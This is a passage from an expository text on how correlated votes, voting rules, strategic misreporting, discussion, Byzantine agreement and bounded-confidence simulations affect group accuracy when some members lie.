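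Lying in real groups is rarely fully independent or fully coordinated. Members may share some information, partly imitate one another and lie for overlapping reasons. The error correlation ρ summarises this dependence in one number, and a standard formula converts it into an equivalent reduction in group size.

Score each report 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and let every report have accuracy r. The variance of a single score is r(1 − r). If the n reports are independent, the variance of their total is n times that. If every pair of reports has correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρr(1 − r), so the variance of the total is

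n r(1 − r) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets shows how much more the total fluctuates than it would with independent voters. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective group size,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the number of independent voters whose average would fluctuate as much. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, take the formula from survey statistics, where it is known as the Kish design effect. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.04, a group of 101 has an effective size of about 20, and no group can have an effective size above 25.

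The effective size can provide a guarantee. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average when only its variance is known. When applied to a vote, it implies that the majority is more reliable than a single member if the effective size exceeds

(r / (r − ½))².

This is a little over 12 voters for r = 0.7, about 27 for r = 0.62, and 36 for r = 0.6. The guarantee holds whatever causes the correlation.

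Krishna Ladha derived such conditions in 1992. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), they depend on the voters' average accuracy and overall dependence. Ladha also showed that negative correlation between groups of voters can make a majority more reliable, even if some of them are poorly informed. Liars who take turns would be an example, because they never all lie at once. Pivato proves a more general result for large populations that covers many voting rules besides majority voting. A suitable rule finds the right answer if the average correlation between voters shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This can happen when people influence only a limited number of others, but not when a fixed share of the population takes orders from one source.

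In an example from Grofman and colleagues, a small correlation between votes cancels the benefit of voting. Each voter is right 60% of the time, follows an equally accurate leader with probability 0.2, and otherwise votes independently. On average, 68% of votes are correct when the leader is right and 48% when the leader is wrong. The majority in a large group therefore almost always agrees with the leader, so it is right only about 60% of the time.

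*Bridging Dependence* (2026) connects models of this type with the usual measures of correlation. When the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation ρ is the square of the probability of following, which is 0.04 here. The effective size approaches 25, and 25 independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 would be right about 85% of the time, but the actual group does no better than one person. The guarantee from Cantelli's inequality doesn't apply because it requires an effective size of 36.

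Effective size is misleading in this example because it depends only on how much the number of correct votes varies, while reliability depends on how often that number falls below half. In a very large group, the majority is right on exactly the questions where more than half of the votes are correct on average. Fortuna and Bertalanič make the same point about repeated answers from one AI model. Voting makes the model's most common answer win more reliably, but that helps only on questions where that answer is right.

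Three large groups can have the same average accuracy, 0.62, and the same correlation, 0.17, and yet differ greatly in reliability.

| How accurate the votes are across questions | Reliability of a very large majority |
|---|---|
| 42% correct on half of questions, 82% on the rest | 50% |
| 22% correct on a fifth of questions, 72% on the rest | 80% |
| About 50.5% correct on three quarters of questions, 97% on the rest | 100% |

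The first row describes the coordinated informed liars with f = 0.4 and λ = 0.5. All three groups have an effective size of at most about six, and that figure does not distinguish them. Kaniovski (2008) proves a similar point for groups of any size. In one of his models, positive correlation makes the majority less reliable, and adding voters can reduce reliability up to a certain group size and increase it beyond that. In another, correlation has no effect on reliability.

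Correlation limits how much voting can change reliability. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that the reliability of a very large majority differs from the average accuracy r by at most 2r(1 − r)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. With r = 0.62 and ρ = 0.17, reliability could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. With ρ = 0.9, it must be between 57% and 67%, so voting can't help or harm much.

One possible response to correlation is to divide the group into panels that vote separately and let the majority of panels decide. Pivato cites a 1986 argument by Guillermo Owen that this can be more reliable than a single vote if members are correlated within their panels. Panels help when the liars are already concentrated in one part of the group. Suppose that coordinated informed liars make up 40% of a large group with p = 0.7, and completely fill two of its five panels. They lose three to two, although they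 would win a single vote. But panels make matters worse when the liars can spread out strategically, because they then need just over 29% of the members in each of three panels, which is only about 17% of the whole group.

### Supermajority and unanimity rules

A group can also require more than a simple majority. Under a supermajority rule, an answer wins only if it gets a set share of the votes, such as two thirds. Under a unanimity rule, it needs all of them. If neither answer gets enough votes, the group makes no decision. A group can therefore fail in two ways, by accepting a false answer or by reaching no decision, and a rule that prevents one may cause the other.

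The table shows how often a group of eleven reaches each outcome, again with p = 0.7, f = 0.4 and λ = 0.5 where there are liars. A two-thirds majority requires eight votes.

| Rule | Outcome | Everyone candid | Independent lies | Coordinated informed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Right | 92% | 80% | 64% |
| | False answer accepted | 8% | 20% | 36% |
| | No decision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
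| Two thirds | Right | 57% | 35% | 46% |
| | False answer accepted | 0.4% | 2% | 13% |
| | No decision | 43% | 63% | 41% |
| Unanimity | Right | 2% | 0.5% | 6% |
| | False answer accepted | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| | No decision | 98% | 99.5% | 94% |

Requiring eight votes cuts false acceptances to about a tenth when the lies are independent, because independent liars rarely produce a large majority for a false answer. When the lies are coordinated and informed, it cuts false acceptances only to about a third. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates them in every case, but the group then hardly ever decides anything, because one persistent liar can block a decision.

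In a large group where an answer needs a share Q of the votes to win, coordinated informed liars can block the right answer once they make up more than 1 − Q/p of the group. They can get the wrong answer accepted once they make up more than 1 − (1 − Q)/p. For a simple majority, the two thresholds are the same, about 29% when p = 0.7. With the same p, a two-thirds rule raises the threshold for getting the wrong answer accepted to about 52%, but lowers the threshold for blocking the right answer to about 5%.

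Whether a two-thirds rule helps a very large group depends on how members lie. When 40% of members lie independently on half of questions, 62% of votes are correct on every question, so a simple majority is always right and a two-thirds rule never produces a decision. If those liars instead know the right answers and all lie on the same half of questions, the false answer gets 58% of the votes on that half. A simple majority is then wrong on those questions, while a two-thirds rule leaves them undecided. On the other half, the right answer gets 82% and wins under either rule.

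The choice also depends on the cost of having no decision. Suppose, as before, that evacuating the valley costs 1 unit, staying costs 10 if the dam fails, and the dam has an even chance of failing. The minister stays only if the eleven advisers decide that the dam will hold, and evacuates if they reach no decision. If every adviser is candid, following a simple majority has an expected cost of 0.89, and a two-thirds rule reduces it to 0.73. With independent lies, the costs are 1.52 and 0.92, so a simple majority is worse than always evacuating, which costs 1, but the two-thirds rule is still slightly better. With coordinated informed lies, the costs are 2.29 and 1.34, so the minister should ignore the advisers under either rule.

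Grofman and colleagues report jury models that seem to contradict this case for stricter rules, because simple majority verdicts convict fewer innocent defendants and acquit fewer guilty ones than unanimous verdicts do. In those models, however, jurors who disagree at first can still move towards a verdict, so a split first ballot need not end in a hung jury. A key assumption is that a minority that is right is no more likely to persuade the others than an equally large minority that is wrong. The models also assume that jurors are competent, so a unanimity rule gives a mistaken minority a chance to talk the others out of a correct verdict that a majority vote on the first ballot would have settled.

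## Does discussion before the decision help when some speakers lie?

So far the liars have lied at fixed rates, regardless of the voting rule or what the others did. Real people usually misreport for a reason. Discussion can remove some of those reasons and add others, so its effect depends partly on why members lie.

### Voting against one's own evidence

In the jury of nine described earlier, jurors who all wanted the right answer misreported because each vote mattered only if the others split evenly. Austen-Smith and Banks analysed this problem in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) and found that sincere voting is not, in general, a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

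In *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2023) give an example of a vote on strict rules for a virus. Each voter has a 90% chance of seeing alarming evidence if the virus is dangerous and a 40% chance if it is fairly harmless. Suppose there are eleven voters and both possibilities are equally likely at first. A voter who sees alarming evidence is then 69% sure that the virus is dangerous. But if the other ten vote according to their evidence and split five to five, that split is about 135 times as likely with a harmless virus as with a dangerous one. Together, the voter's own evidence and the split make the odds about 60 to 1 that the virus is harmless, so the voter votes against strict rules.

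If everyone reasoned this way, the group would reject strict rules regardless of the evidence. No member could change that result alone, so it would be an equilibrium, though a very bad one. Austen-Smith and Banks concluded that nobody had yet given a satisfactory rational-choice foundation for the claim that majorities do better than individuals.

Later work partly filled the gap. When all voters want the same thing, the voting pattern that serves them best must be an equilibrium, because if one voter could do better by changing their vote, everyone would do better and the pattern would not be the best. So if sincere voting works well, some equilibrium works at least as well. Some voters may misreport in that equilibrium, as another of Han and colleagues' examples shows when scaled up to a large electorate. In the example, 20% of voters always want strict rules, 30% never do, and 50% want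 them only if the virus is dangerous. Strict rules need 60% of the vote. Alarming evidence reaches 80% of voters if the virus is dangerous and 60% if it is not.

If the undecided half vote according to their evidence, strict rules get exactly 60% when the virus is dangerous, so they fail about half the time. If undecided voters who see reassuring evidence still vote for strict rules a quarter of the time, support rises to 62.5% when the virus is dangerous and 55% when it is not, and a large electorate makes the right decision in both cases. The misreports correct for a voting threshold that doesn't suit the evidence. Han and colleagues prove that in large electorates of this type, voters reach the decision an informed majority would make whenever no group of them could gain noticeably by changing its votes together.

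Unanimity rules create a stronger reason to misreport. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed them in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Under unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote "guilty". A juror whose own evidence points to innocence may then reason that so many others are unlikely to all be wrong. In equilibrium, such jurors are more likely to vote "guilty" in larger juries. The table gives the results for p = 0.7 when guilt and innocence are equally likely, both kinds of error are equally bad, and anything short of a unanimous "guilty" vote means acquittal.

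| Jurors | Chance that a juror with evidence of innocence votes "guilty" | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% |
| Very many | Near 100% | 23% | 47% |

Jurors who vote according to their evidence would almost never convict an innocent defendant under a unanimity rule, but strategic jurors remove that protection by voting against their evidence. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen explains that the unanimity rule gives jurors perverse incentives and that enlarging the jury can make wrongful convictions more likely.

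### When talk restores honesty

These jurors misreport because they have to guess what the others know. If they could share their evidence first, they would not need to guess. Peter Coughlan modelled this in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) by adding a straw poll, a non-binding vote held before the real one. Jurors with the same standard of proof can report their evidence honestly in the poll, count the results and all vote for the verdict that the total supports. Lying in the poll could only push the group towards a verdict the liar would also think wrong.

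With three jurors and p = 0.7, the strategic jurors in the table are right 68% of the time under unanimity. If they share their evidence honestly and vote for the verdict that most of it supports, they are right 78% of the time. With six jurors, doing this raises their accuracy from 66% to 84%, if they break ties in the evidence at random.

Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv showed in *Deliberative Voting* (2007) that discussion can also make the voting rule nearly irrelevant. Suppose the members talk, settle on an answer and all vote for it. Unless the rule requires unanimity or lets one vote decide, no single member can change the result by voting differently. Any agreement the members could sustain under a simple majority rule is therefore also stable under a two-thirds rule. The agreement may still be a poor one. If everybody expects the others to ignore the discussion, nobody has a reason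 to tell the truth in it.

Honesty is harder to sustain when members have different standards of proof. Suppose that two of three jurors want to be 80% sure before they convict, while the third needs to be only 60% sure. If each juror's evidence is correct with probability p = 0.7, two pieces of evidence for guilt and one for innocence make guilt 70% likely, and three pieces for guilt make it 93% likely. The two cautious jurors will therefore convict only if all three report evidence of guilt.

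The third juror's report matters only if both of the others report guilt. In that case the third juror wants a conviction even if their own evidence points to innocence, so they claim to have evidence of guilt. If the cautious jurors believe the claim, they convict when the jury's combined evidence makes guilt only 70% likely. If they expect the lie, they ignore the third juror's report, and the jury decides on two pieces of evidence instead of three. Although no juror wants to convict an innocent person, a difference in how much certainty they require is enough to make one of them lie.

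### Opposed interests

Some members want the group to reach the wrong answer. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, describe a community voting on a housing tax. Landlords want the tax if it will raise rents, and tenants want it if it will lower them. Nobody knows which will happen, but everyone has a hunch. Each group can coordinate its votes.

Suppose that landlords are the majority, that each person's hunch is right with probability 0.7, and that landlords vote according to their hunches. The tenants could all vote for the tax. If the tax would lower rents, 30% of the landlords wrongly vote for it too, and together with the tenants they can pass it, which helps the tenants and hurts the landlords. If the tax would raise rents, it would have passed anyway, so the tenants lose nothing by voting for it.

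This works if landlords make up less than 1/(2p) of the community, or about 71%. The tenants then make up more than about 29%, the same share that coordinated informed liars need to defeat a large majority vote. But the tenants don't know the truth, and they succeed only when the tax would lower rents, whereas informed liars succeed on every question they choose.

The landlords could respond by voting against the tax more often, but the tenants could then do the same and block it when it would raise rents. Deng and colleagues prove that below a certain majority share, no pattern of voting is stable once groups can coordinate. They also design a voting procedure that works with a smaller majority in some cases. Under their assumptions, however, no procedure can reliably produce the decision the majority would want if it knew the facts when the two sides are too close in size. Reaching that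 decision is also harder when hunches are less accurate.

These results allow coalitions of any size, whereas *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) limits how many voters can coordinate. If that number stays below a threshold, the informed majority can get the result it wants in a stable outcome, even when it is only slightly larger than the minority. The threshold rises when voters have more accurate information. In a group that contains liars, a large minority with bad intentions may therefore be less dangerous than a smaller one that can coordinate.

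These voters do not discuss their evidence before they vote. If they did, members with opposed interests would have no reason to tell one another the truth. A landlord who heard a tenant predict higher rents would have to consider why the tenant wanted landlords to believe it.

### Discussion in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers can compare what people say with the evidence they were given. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports on groups of three or six that decided by majority or by unanimity, with or without a straw poll. Each group had to work out which of two jars it had been assigned, one with seven red balls and three blue or one with three red and seven blue. Each member privately saw one ball, so p was 0.7, and everybody earned more if the group was right.

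One colour stood for guilt. Under unanimity without a straw poll, about 36% of members in groups of three and about 48% in groups of six voted "guilty" after seeing a ball that suggested innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts 31% and 65%, as shown in the table above. Many members therefore voted against their own evidence, as the model predicts, but the rate rose less with group size than predicted.

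That difference reverses one of the theory's conclusions. If members with evidence of guilt always vote "guilty", the observed rates imply that groups of three convict about 17% of innocent defendants and groups of six convict about 7%. The model predicts 14% and 19%. The experiment supports the claim that unanimity makes people misreport, but not that it makes larger juries more likely than smaller ones to convict the innocent.

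When the groups held a straw poll, most members reported their ball truthfully, but some did not. Members still gave their own ball more weight in the final vote than the theory predicts. A straw poll is also a very limited form of discussion, because nobody can explain their vote or question anyone else's.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let members exchange free-form messages. They compared groups with shared interests to groups with conflicting ones, under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the direction theory predicts. With discussion, the differences became much smaller and groups made better decisions under every rule. Members usually addressed the whole group and consistently revealed what they had seen, and their messages predicted the final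 decision well.

The most surprising result is how honest groups with conflicting interests were, because theory predicts that some of their members should lie. People may dislike lying, or may not work out when it would benefit them. Either tendency would also help real committees. But the members in these experiments were strangers playing for small sums, and nobody joined a group in order to deceive it. The results suggest that people with ordinary conflicts of interest lie less than purely selfish people would. They don't show how well a group copes with a member determined to mislead it.

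### True evidence, selectively disclosed

Members may be able to influence a group's decision without lying. *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (Chingoma and Haret, 2023) models a group that chooses between two options, one of which has more evidence in its favour. Each member holds some of the evidence and prefers the option better supported by the evidence they know. All the evidence is genuine, and members who disagree with the current winner can disclose what they hold for the option they prefer.

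In one example, the better option has three pieces of evidence and the worse one has two. Each of three members holds a different piece for the better option, and the third member also holds both pieces for the worse one. The group at first favours the better option by two to one. The third member then discloses both pieces for the worse option. Each member now knows of one piece for the better option and two for the worse, so the other two switch. Nobody discloses anything further, because nobody still prefers the better option.

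The members in this model want the right answer, but a manipulator could exploit the same process. If members disclose evidence only for an option they think strictly better, the right option is certain to win only if it has at least n times as much evidence as the other, where n is the number of members. That threshold is set by the worst possible distribution of evidence, and in Chingoma and Haret's simulations the right option often won with a much smaller lead. It was most likely to lose when the evidence for the wrong option was concentrated among a few members.

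The order of speaking also matters. In one of the procedures studied, members take turns disclosing one piece of evidence at a time, and the right option wins if supporters of the wrong one speak first and no member starts out undecided. A chair can't arrange this order without knowing which option is right, and one who prefers the wrong option might have supporters of the right one speak first. A more practical precaution is to ask all members for everything they know, including evidence against the option they prefer. In the example, that would have revealed all five pieces of evidence and kept the group on the better option.

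### Repeated discussion in small groups

Lies can also accumulate when people discuss a question several times, because someone who believes a lie will later repeat it honestly. A simple model shows how much lying this process can withstand. Each member of a large population hears reports from three others, chosen at random, and adopts the majority view. Everyone then repeats this with three new reports. Each report is a misreport with probability a. If part-time liars lie independently, a is fλ, the share of all reports that are lies.

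Let x be the share of members who currently hold the true belief. At the start, x equals the signal accuracy p. The earlier formula for report accuracy, with x in place of p and a in place of λ, gives the probability of a true report:

q = x(1 − a) + (1 − x)a.

A member ends the round with the true belief if at least two of the three reports are true. All three are true with probability q³, and exactly two are true with probability 3q²(1 − q). The new share of members who are right is therefore

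x′ = 3q² − 2q³.

The table shows what happens when 70% of members are right at first.

| Share of reports that are lies, a | Right after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 86% | 93% | 94% |
| 1/6 | 70% | 68% | 66% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 61% | 56% | 50% |

The dividing line is a = 1/6. To see why, let d be the true belief's lead over an even split, so that x = ½ + d. Lying multiplies this lead by 1 − 2a. Taking the majority of three reports multiplies a small lead by about 3/2. Together they give

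d′ = (3/2)(1 − 2a)d − 2(1 − 2a)³d³.

When d is small, the last term hardly matters, so the lead grows only if (3/2)(1 − 2a) is greater than 1, which requires a to be below 1/6. If a is below 1/6, the last term stops the growth before everyone is right, because some members always hear two or more false reports. If a is above 1/6, lying reduces the lead in each round by more than following the majority increases it, and the population drifts towards an even split however well informed it was at first.

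Discussion therefore helps when a tenth of reports are lies. If this population voted immediately, 66% of votes would be correct, counting both errors and lies. After ten rounds of discussion, 85% would be correct. But discussion does harm when a fifth of reports are lies. In an immediate vote, 62% of votes would be correct, which is enough for a large group to be almost certain to reach the right answer. After ten rounds, only 54% would be correct, and the group would need about ten times as many independent voters to be equally reliable.

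A single large vote can give the right answer as long as independent lies make up less than half of all reports, because it compares many reports at once. A small lead is clear among thousands of votes but easily lost among three reports. In repeated discussion, each member draws a conclusion from a small sample and passes on only that conclusion, so the next listener can't tell whether it came from strong evidence or from two lies.

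Hearing more reports in each round raises the limit on a, to 23% with five reports, about 32% with eleven, and about 44% with 101. A committee that hears all its members before anyone forms a new opinion can therefore tolerate more lying than one whose members talk in small groups.

Coordinated liars who know the truth do more damage here, as they do in a vote. Suppose a fixed share of the population knows the truth and denies it in every round, while everyone else is candid. With p = 0.7, the truth survives only if these liars are at most about 9% of the population. In a single large vote, the limit is 29%. Even if every candid member is right at the start, the truth cannot survive when liars exceed one ninth of the population, because the candid members get no new evidence of the truth.

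Earlier researchers found the same threshold of 1/6 while working on other problems. John von Neumann, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), studied how to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. One of his parts takes three inputs and returns the majority, but gives the wrong output with a fixed probability. A chain of such parts can preserve a signal only if that probability is below 1/6. The error happens after the majority is taken in his model and before it in the discussion model. At an error rate of 0.1, his signal settles at about 85% correct, compared with 94% for the members' beliefs. About 85% of the members' reports are also true, so the two models follow the same process but measure the correct share at different stages.

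Serge Galam, a physicist, applied a similar rule to politics in *Contrarian deterministic effects on opinion dynamics* (2004). People in his model discuss two parties in small groups and adopt their group's majority choice, but a fixed proportion of "contrarians" then switch to the other party. In groups of three, contrarians above one sixth of the population produce an even split, which Galam links to very close elections. His contrarians change their minds rather than lie, and neither party is the correct answer. The mathematics is the same because reversing a belief and reversing a report both weaken the majority's lead.

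In the discussion model, members get no new evidence after the start, and each round only passes around what they already know, with more lies added. Suppose that in each round a tenth of members set aside what they have heard and look at the facts for themselves, with a 70% chance of being right. When a fifth of reports are lies, the share of members who are right then settles at about 60% instead of 50%, so a large final vote would still give the right answer.

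When lying is rarer, fresh evidence can make a population less accurate, because each new observation is less accurate than the beliefs it replaces. With a = 0.1 and fresh evidence, 88% hold the true belief in the long run, whatever the starting point. Without fresh evidence, the share is 94% if most people are right at first, but only 6% if most are wrong. Since nobody knows in advance whether the majority is right, protection against a wrong start will usually be worth the loss of accuracy.

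These figures describe large populations. In a group of eleven, members soon hear the same people repeatedly, and a few unlucky rounds can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Their errors also become more alike, as they did in Hahn and colleagues' simulations of communicating voters, so a final vote corrects fewer of them. Such a group is safer recording everyone's private judgement before the discussion. It can then compare those judgements with the final vote and look for the reason behind any large change.

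### Agreement when members may deceive one another

A liar can also tell different people different things in private. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They were interested in computer systems in which faulty parts send conflicting information, but they described the parts as generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who then compare what they received. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

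With three generals, even one traitor makes it impossible to guarantee that loyal lieutenants will both obey a loyal commander and act alike. Suppose lieutenant A receives the order to attack, but lieutenant B tells A that the commander ordered a retreat. If B is the traitor, the commander is loyal and A must attack. If the commander is the traitor, B may be telling the truth. A sees the same messages in both cases, so A must attack in both. For the same reason, a loyal B who receives the order to retreat must retreat, even if A reports an order to attack. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things by sending them different orders.

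Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order they received, and each then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have two true versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

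In general, withstanding m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals. If 3m were enough, three generals could each play the parts of m of them and so withstand one traitor, which is impossible. The solution for larger groups repeats the exchange over m + 1 rounds of messages. If the generals can use unforgeable signatures, this minimum no longer applies. Lieutenant B could no longer invent an order, and the lieutenants would expose a commander who signed two different orders as soon as they compared them.

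With this method, the minister's eleven advisers could withstand three liars, but withstanding four would require thirteen advisers. The group has four liars, but each lies on only half of all questions. If they decide independently when to lie, all four lie on one question in sixteen, and the guarantee holds for the other fifteen. If they coordinate to lie on the same questions, the guarantee fails on half of all questions.

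The bound also assumes the worst kind of liar, who knows the procedure and can send each member a different message. In an open meeting, everyone hears the same statement from each speaker. A liar can still mislead the members, but signatures are not needed to prevent conflicting messages. The members in Goeree and Yariv's experiment mostly chose public discussion themselves.

The procedure is meant to make loyal members agree, whatever they believe, so they may agree on something false. If ten candid advisers all wrongly think that the dam will hold and one liar disagrees, a successful procedure will lead the ten to agree that it will hold. The bound doesn't depend on how accurate the members' signals are. A group can also find the truth without meeting the bound, as the minister's eleven advisers usually do by simple majority.

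## What do agent-based models predict for communities that contain deceivers?

In the repeated-discussion model above, members hear three people at random and learn nothing new about the facts, but members of a real community choose whom to listen to and can sometimes check the facts for themselves. A model with these features soon becomes too complicated to solve by hand, so researchers write rules for many simple agents, run the rules on a computer and record what the agents end up believing.

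### Averaging with like-minded neighbours

Ulrich Krause and Rainer Hegselmann developed the bounded confidence model in the early 2000s. It concerns a question whose answer is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a dam will fail. Each agent starts with an estimate and revises it in rounds. It averages all the estimates that lie within a distance R of its own, and ignores the rest. Evidence may also draw it towards the true value T:

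new opinion = (1 − w) × average opinion within distance R + w × T.

An agent gives weight w to evidence. If w is 0, agents learn only from one another. Fifty agents who start with random estimates come very close to the truth within 25 rounds even if w is 0.1.

This model assumes that everyone says what they think. In *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, Douven and Hegselmann (2021) call such agents truth-seekers and add two other types. Campaigners state the same false value L in every round and ignore other agents' opinions. Free riders average the opinions within their range but ignore evidence. A campaign can aim to convert truth-seekers to L, or just to keep them from believing the true value T. An agent counts as believing a value if its opinion is within 0.001 of it.

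When agents receive no evidence, campaigners can convert many of them, and a small group of campaigners sometimes converts more than a large one. In one pair of runs (R = 0.32, L = 0.8), fifty campaigners pulled the nearest agents towards them so quickly that agents with lower estimates were soon out of range. Eight campaigners pulled more slowly, so the agents they were moving stayed close enough to those with lower estimates to bring them along.

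When agents receive evidence, campaigners almost never convert them but can still increase their error. The next table gives the total error of 50 truth-seekers, measured as the sum of their squared distances from the truth over 50 rounds and averaged over 1,000 runs. The true value is 0.1 and w is 0.5. Every row except the first has 25 campaigners. R is fixed at 0.2 in the middle column, while agents in the last column adjust their own range as a defence.

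| Campaigners' claim L | Total error, fixed range | Total error, adjustable range |
|---|---|---|
| No campaigners | 15.78 | 15.76 |
| 0.3 | 21.54 | 15.64 |
| 0.5 | 15.85 | 15.79 |
| 0.7 | 15.83 | 16.10 |

With a fixed range, only the claim closest to the truth does noticeable harm. The update rule shows why. Evidence pulls each truth-seeker towards T with weight w, and campaigners pull it towards L with weight (1 − w)c, where c is their share of the agents it hears. The truth-seekers settle at the average of T and L, weighted by these two pulls. In the second row, c is one third, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/6, and the truth-seekers settle at 0.15 instead of 0.1. That gap adds about 6 to the total error over 50 rounds, nearly all of the measured difference.

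With a claim of 0.5, the same average would be 0.2. But an agent at 0.2 is more than R from the claim (0.3 away), so it stops listening and moves to the truth. A claim further than R/w from the truth, which is 0.4 in this example, cannot have a lasting effect on truth-seekers who hear only campaigners and one another, however many campaigners there are. Douven and Hegselmann conclude that subtle lies usually do more damage than blatant ones, and Trpin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about partial lies told to a single listener, though for a different reason. In the bounded confidence model, a subtle lie works by keeping the liar within range.

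The tolerance of 0.001 makes some of the results look more dramatic than they are. With the settings in the second row, one campaigner among 50 truth-seekers would shift them by only about 0.004, yet all 50 would count as diverted from the truth. Conversion also depends on the tolerance, because evidence keeps truth-seekers at least slightly away from L whenever w is above zero. The few conversions occurred only when campaigners claimed 0.11 and the truth was 0.1, agents gave evidence a weight of only 0.05, and the number of campaigners was close to the maximum of 50. By the same weighted average, 50 campaigners would bring the truth-seekers to within 0.00095 of the claim, just inside the tolerance.

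### Free riders as go-betweens

Campaigners can also affect truth-seekers who never listen to them, if free riders hold opinions between the two groups. One run had 50 truth-seekers, 50 free riders and 30 campaigners, with the truth at 0.1, the campaigners' claim at 0.7, w = 0.5 and R = 0.4. Solving the update rule for this case puts the free riders at about 0.38, close enough to hear both other groups. The truth-seekers are too far from the campaigners to hear them, but they hear the free riders and settle at about 0.19. With R = 0.2, the free riders who started near the truth-seekers joined them, and the truth-seekers reached the truth. With R = 0.34, the outcome depended on the random starting opinions.

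The number of free riders has little effect on whether the truth-seekers miss the truth, but more on how far they miss it. In the run with R = 0.4, ten free riders instead of fifty would leave the truth-seekers at about 0.14. Free riders do more harm when truth-seekers rely more on other people. With 15 campaigners, Douven and Hegselmann found that adding fifty free riders raised the total error only from 19.1 to 19.5 when R was 0.2 and w was 0.5, but from 38.5 to 43.2 when R was 0.3 and w was 0.25.

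In another set of runs, the community always had 90 agents and only the mixture of types varied. When there were few free riders, the truth-seekers reached the truth even if campaigners greatly outnumbered them, but when there were many free riders, a handful of campaigners could stop the truth-seekers from reaching it. Each mixture was run only once, and all the runs used the same values of T, L, R and w.

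### Learning to be more selective

Truth-seekers could protect themselves completely from deceivers by setting R to 0 or w to 1, which would make them ignore everyone else. Douven and Hegselmann reject this because people depend on what others have learned, and finding everything out alone takes a lot of time and effort. Their model leaves out that effort, since each truth-seeker is pulled towards the exact truth in every round without having to do any work. An agent who set w to 1 would be right after one round, and one who set R to 0 would get steadily closer to the truth as long as w was above zero.

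Instead, they tested a defence in which each agent adjusts its range. Agents start with random ranges, and in each round an agent adopts the average range of those it listens to. Campaigners listen to nobody, so their range counts as zero. A truth-seeker who listens to many campaigners therefore narrows its range until their opinions fall outside it. If a third of the agents it listens to are campaigners and the rest have a range of 0.2, its own range falls to 0.13 after one round.

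This adjustment almost eliminated the damage from subtle campaigners, as the last column of the table shows. In another set of runs, the ranges averaged 0.1 and the claim was 0.1 away from the truth. Virtually all truth-seekers ended up believing the truth with adjustable ranges, compared with virtually none with fixed ranges. When the claim was 0.25 away, the adjustment made little difference and may have done slight harm.

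The defence can also backfire for free riders. In one run with fixed ranges, nobody reached the exact truth or adopted the campaigners' claim. With adjustable ranges, every truth-seeker and most free riders reached the truth, but the remaining free riders adopted the false claim. The first outcome would suit a politician who only needs people to doubt the truth, but one who needs a group of committed believers would prefer the second.

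This defence works only if agents can tell how open the others are. In the simulation, the campaigners lie about the question itself, but everyone else knows their true range. A real campaigner could pretend to be open-minded, and Douven and Hegselmann accept that campaigners and free riders will probably present themselves as truth-seekers.

In a final version, agents also copied the weight that others gave to evidence, and each agent changed its habits at its own speed. Truth-seekers who held on to their own weight on evidence were usually more accurate. Those who were slow to change their range were usually less accurate, especially when there were many campaigners. The first result is attributed to free riders and campaigners both giving evidence a weight of zero and passing this habit on, but the formula gives campaigners a weight of one, so the explanation fits only the free riders.

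The campaigners' reports never depend on what others say, but the reports of a member who wanted to steer the group's average would. Suppose ten people average their estimates, nine of them report 0.5 and the tenth believes 0.7. Reporting 0.7 would bring the average to 0.52, while reporting 1 would bring it to 0.55, which is closer to the tenth member's belief. The same member would have no reason to exaggerate if everyone else already said 0.7. Simple averaging therefore encourages people to misreport on questions where they disagree with the group. If an eleventh member believes 0.3 and reports 0, the two exaggerations cancel out.

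### Communities that share evidence

In the bounded confidence model, agents exchange opinions but not their reasons. In another family of models, scientists exchange results. In one example, an established drug works for 50% of patients, and a new one works for either 60% or 40%, but the scientists don't know which. Those who think the new drug is probably better try it on ten patients and share the results with their contacts, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Those who think it is probably worse use the old drug and learn nothing more about the new one.

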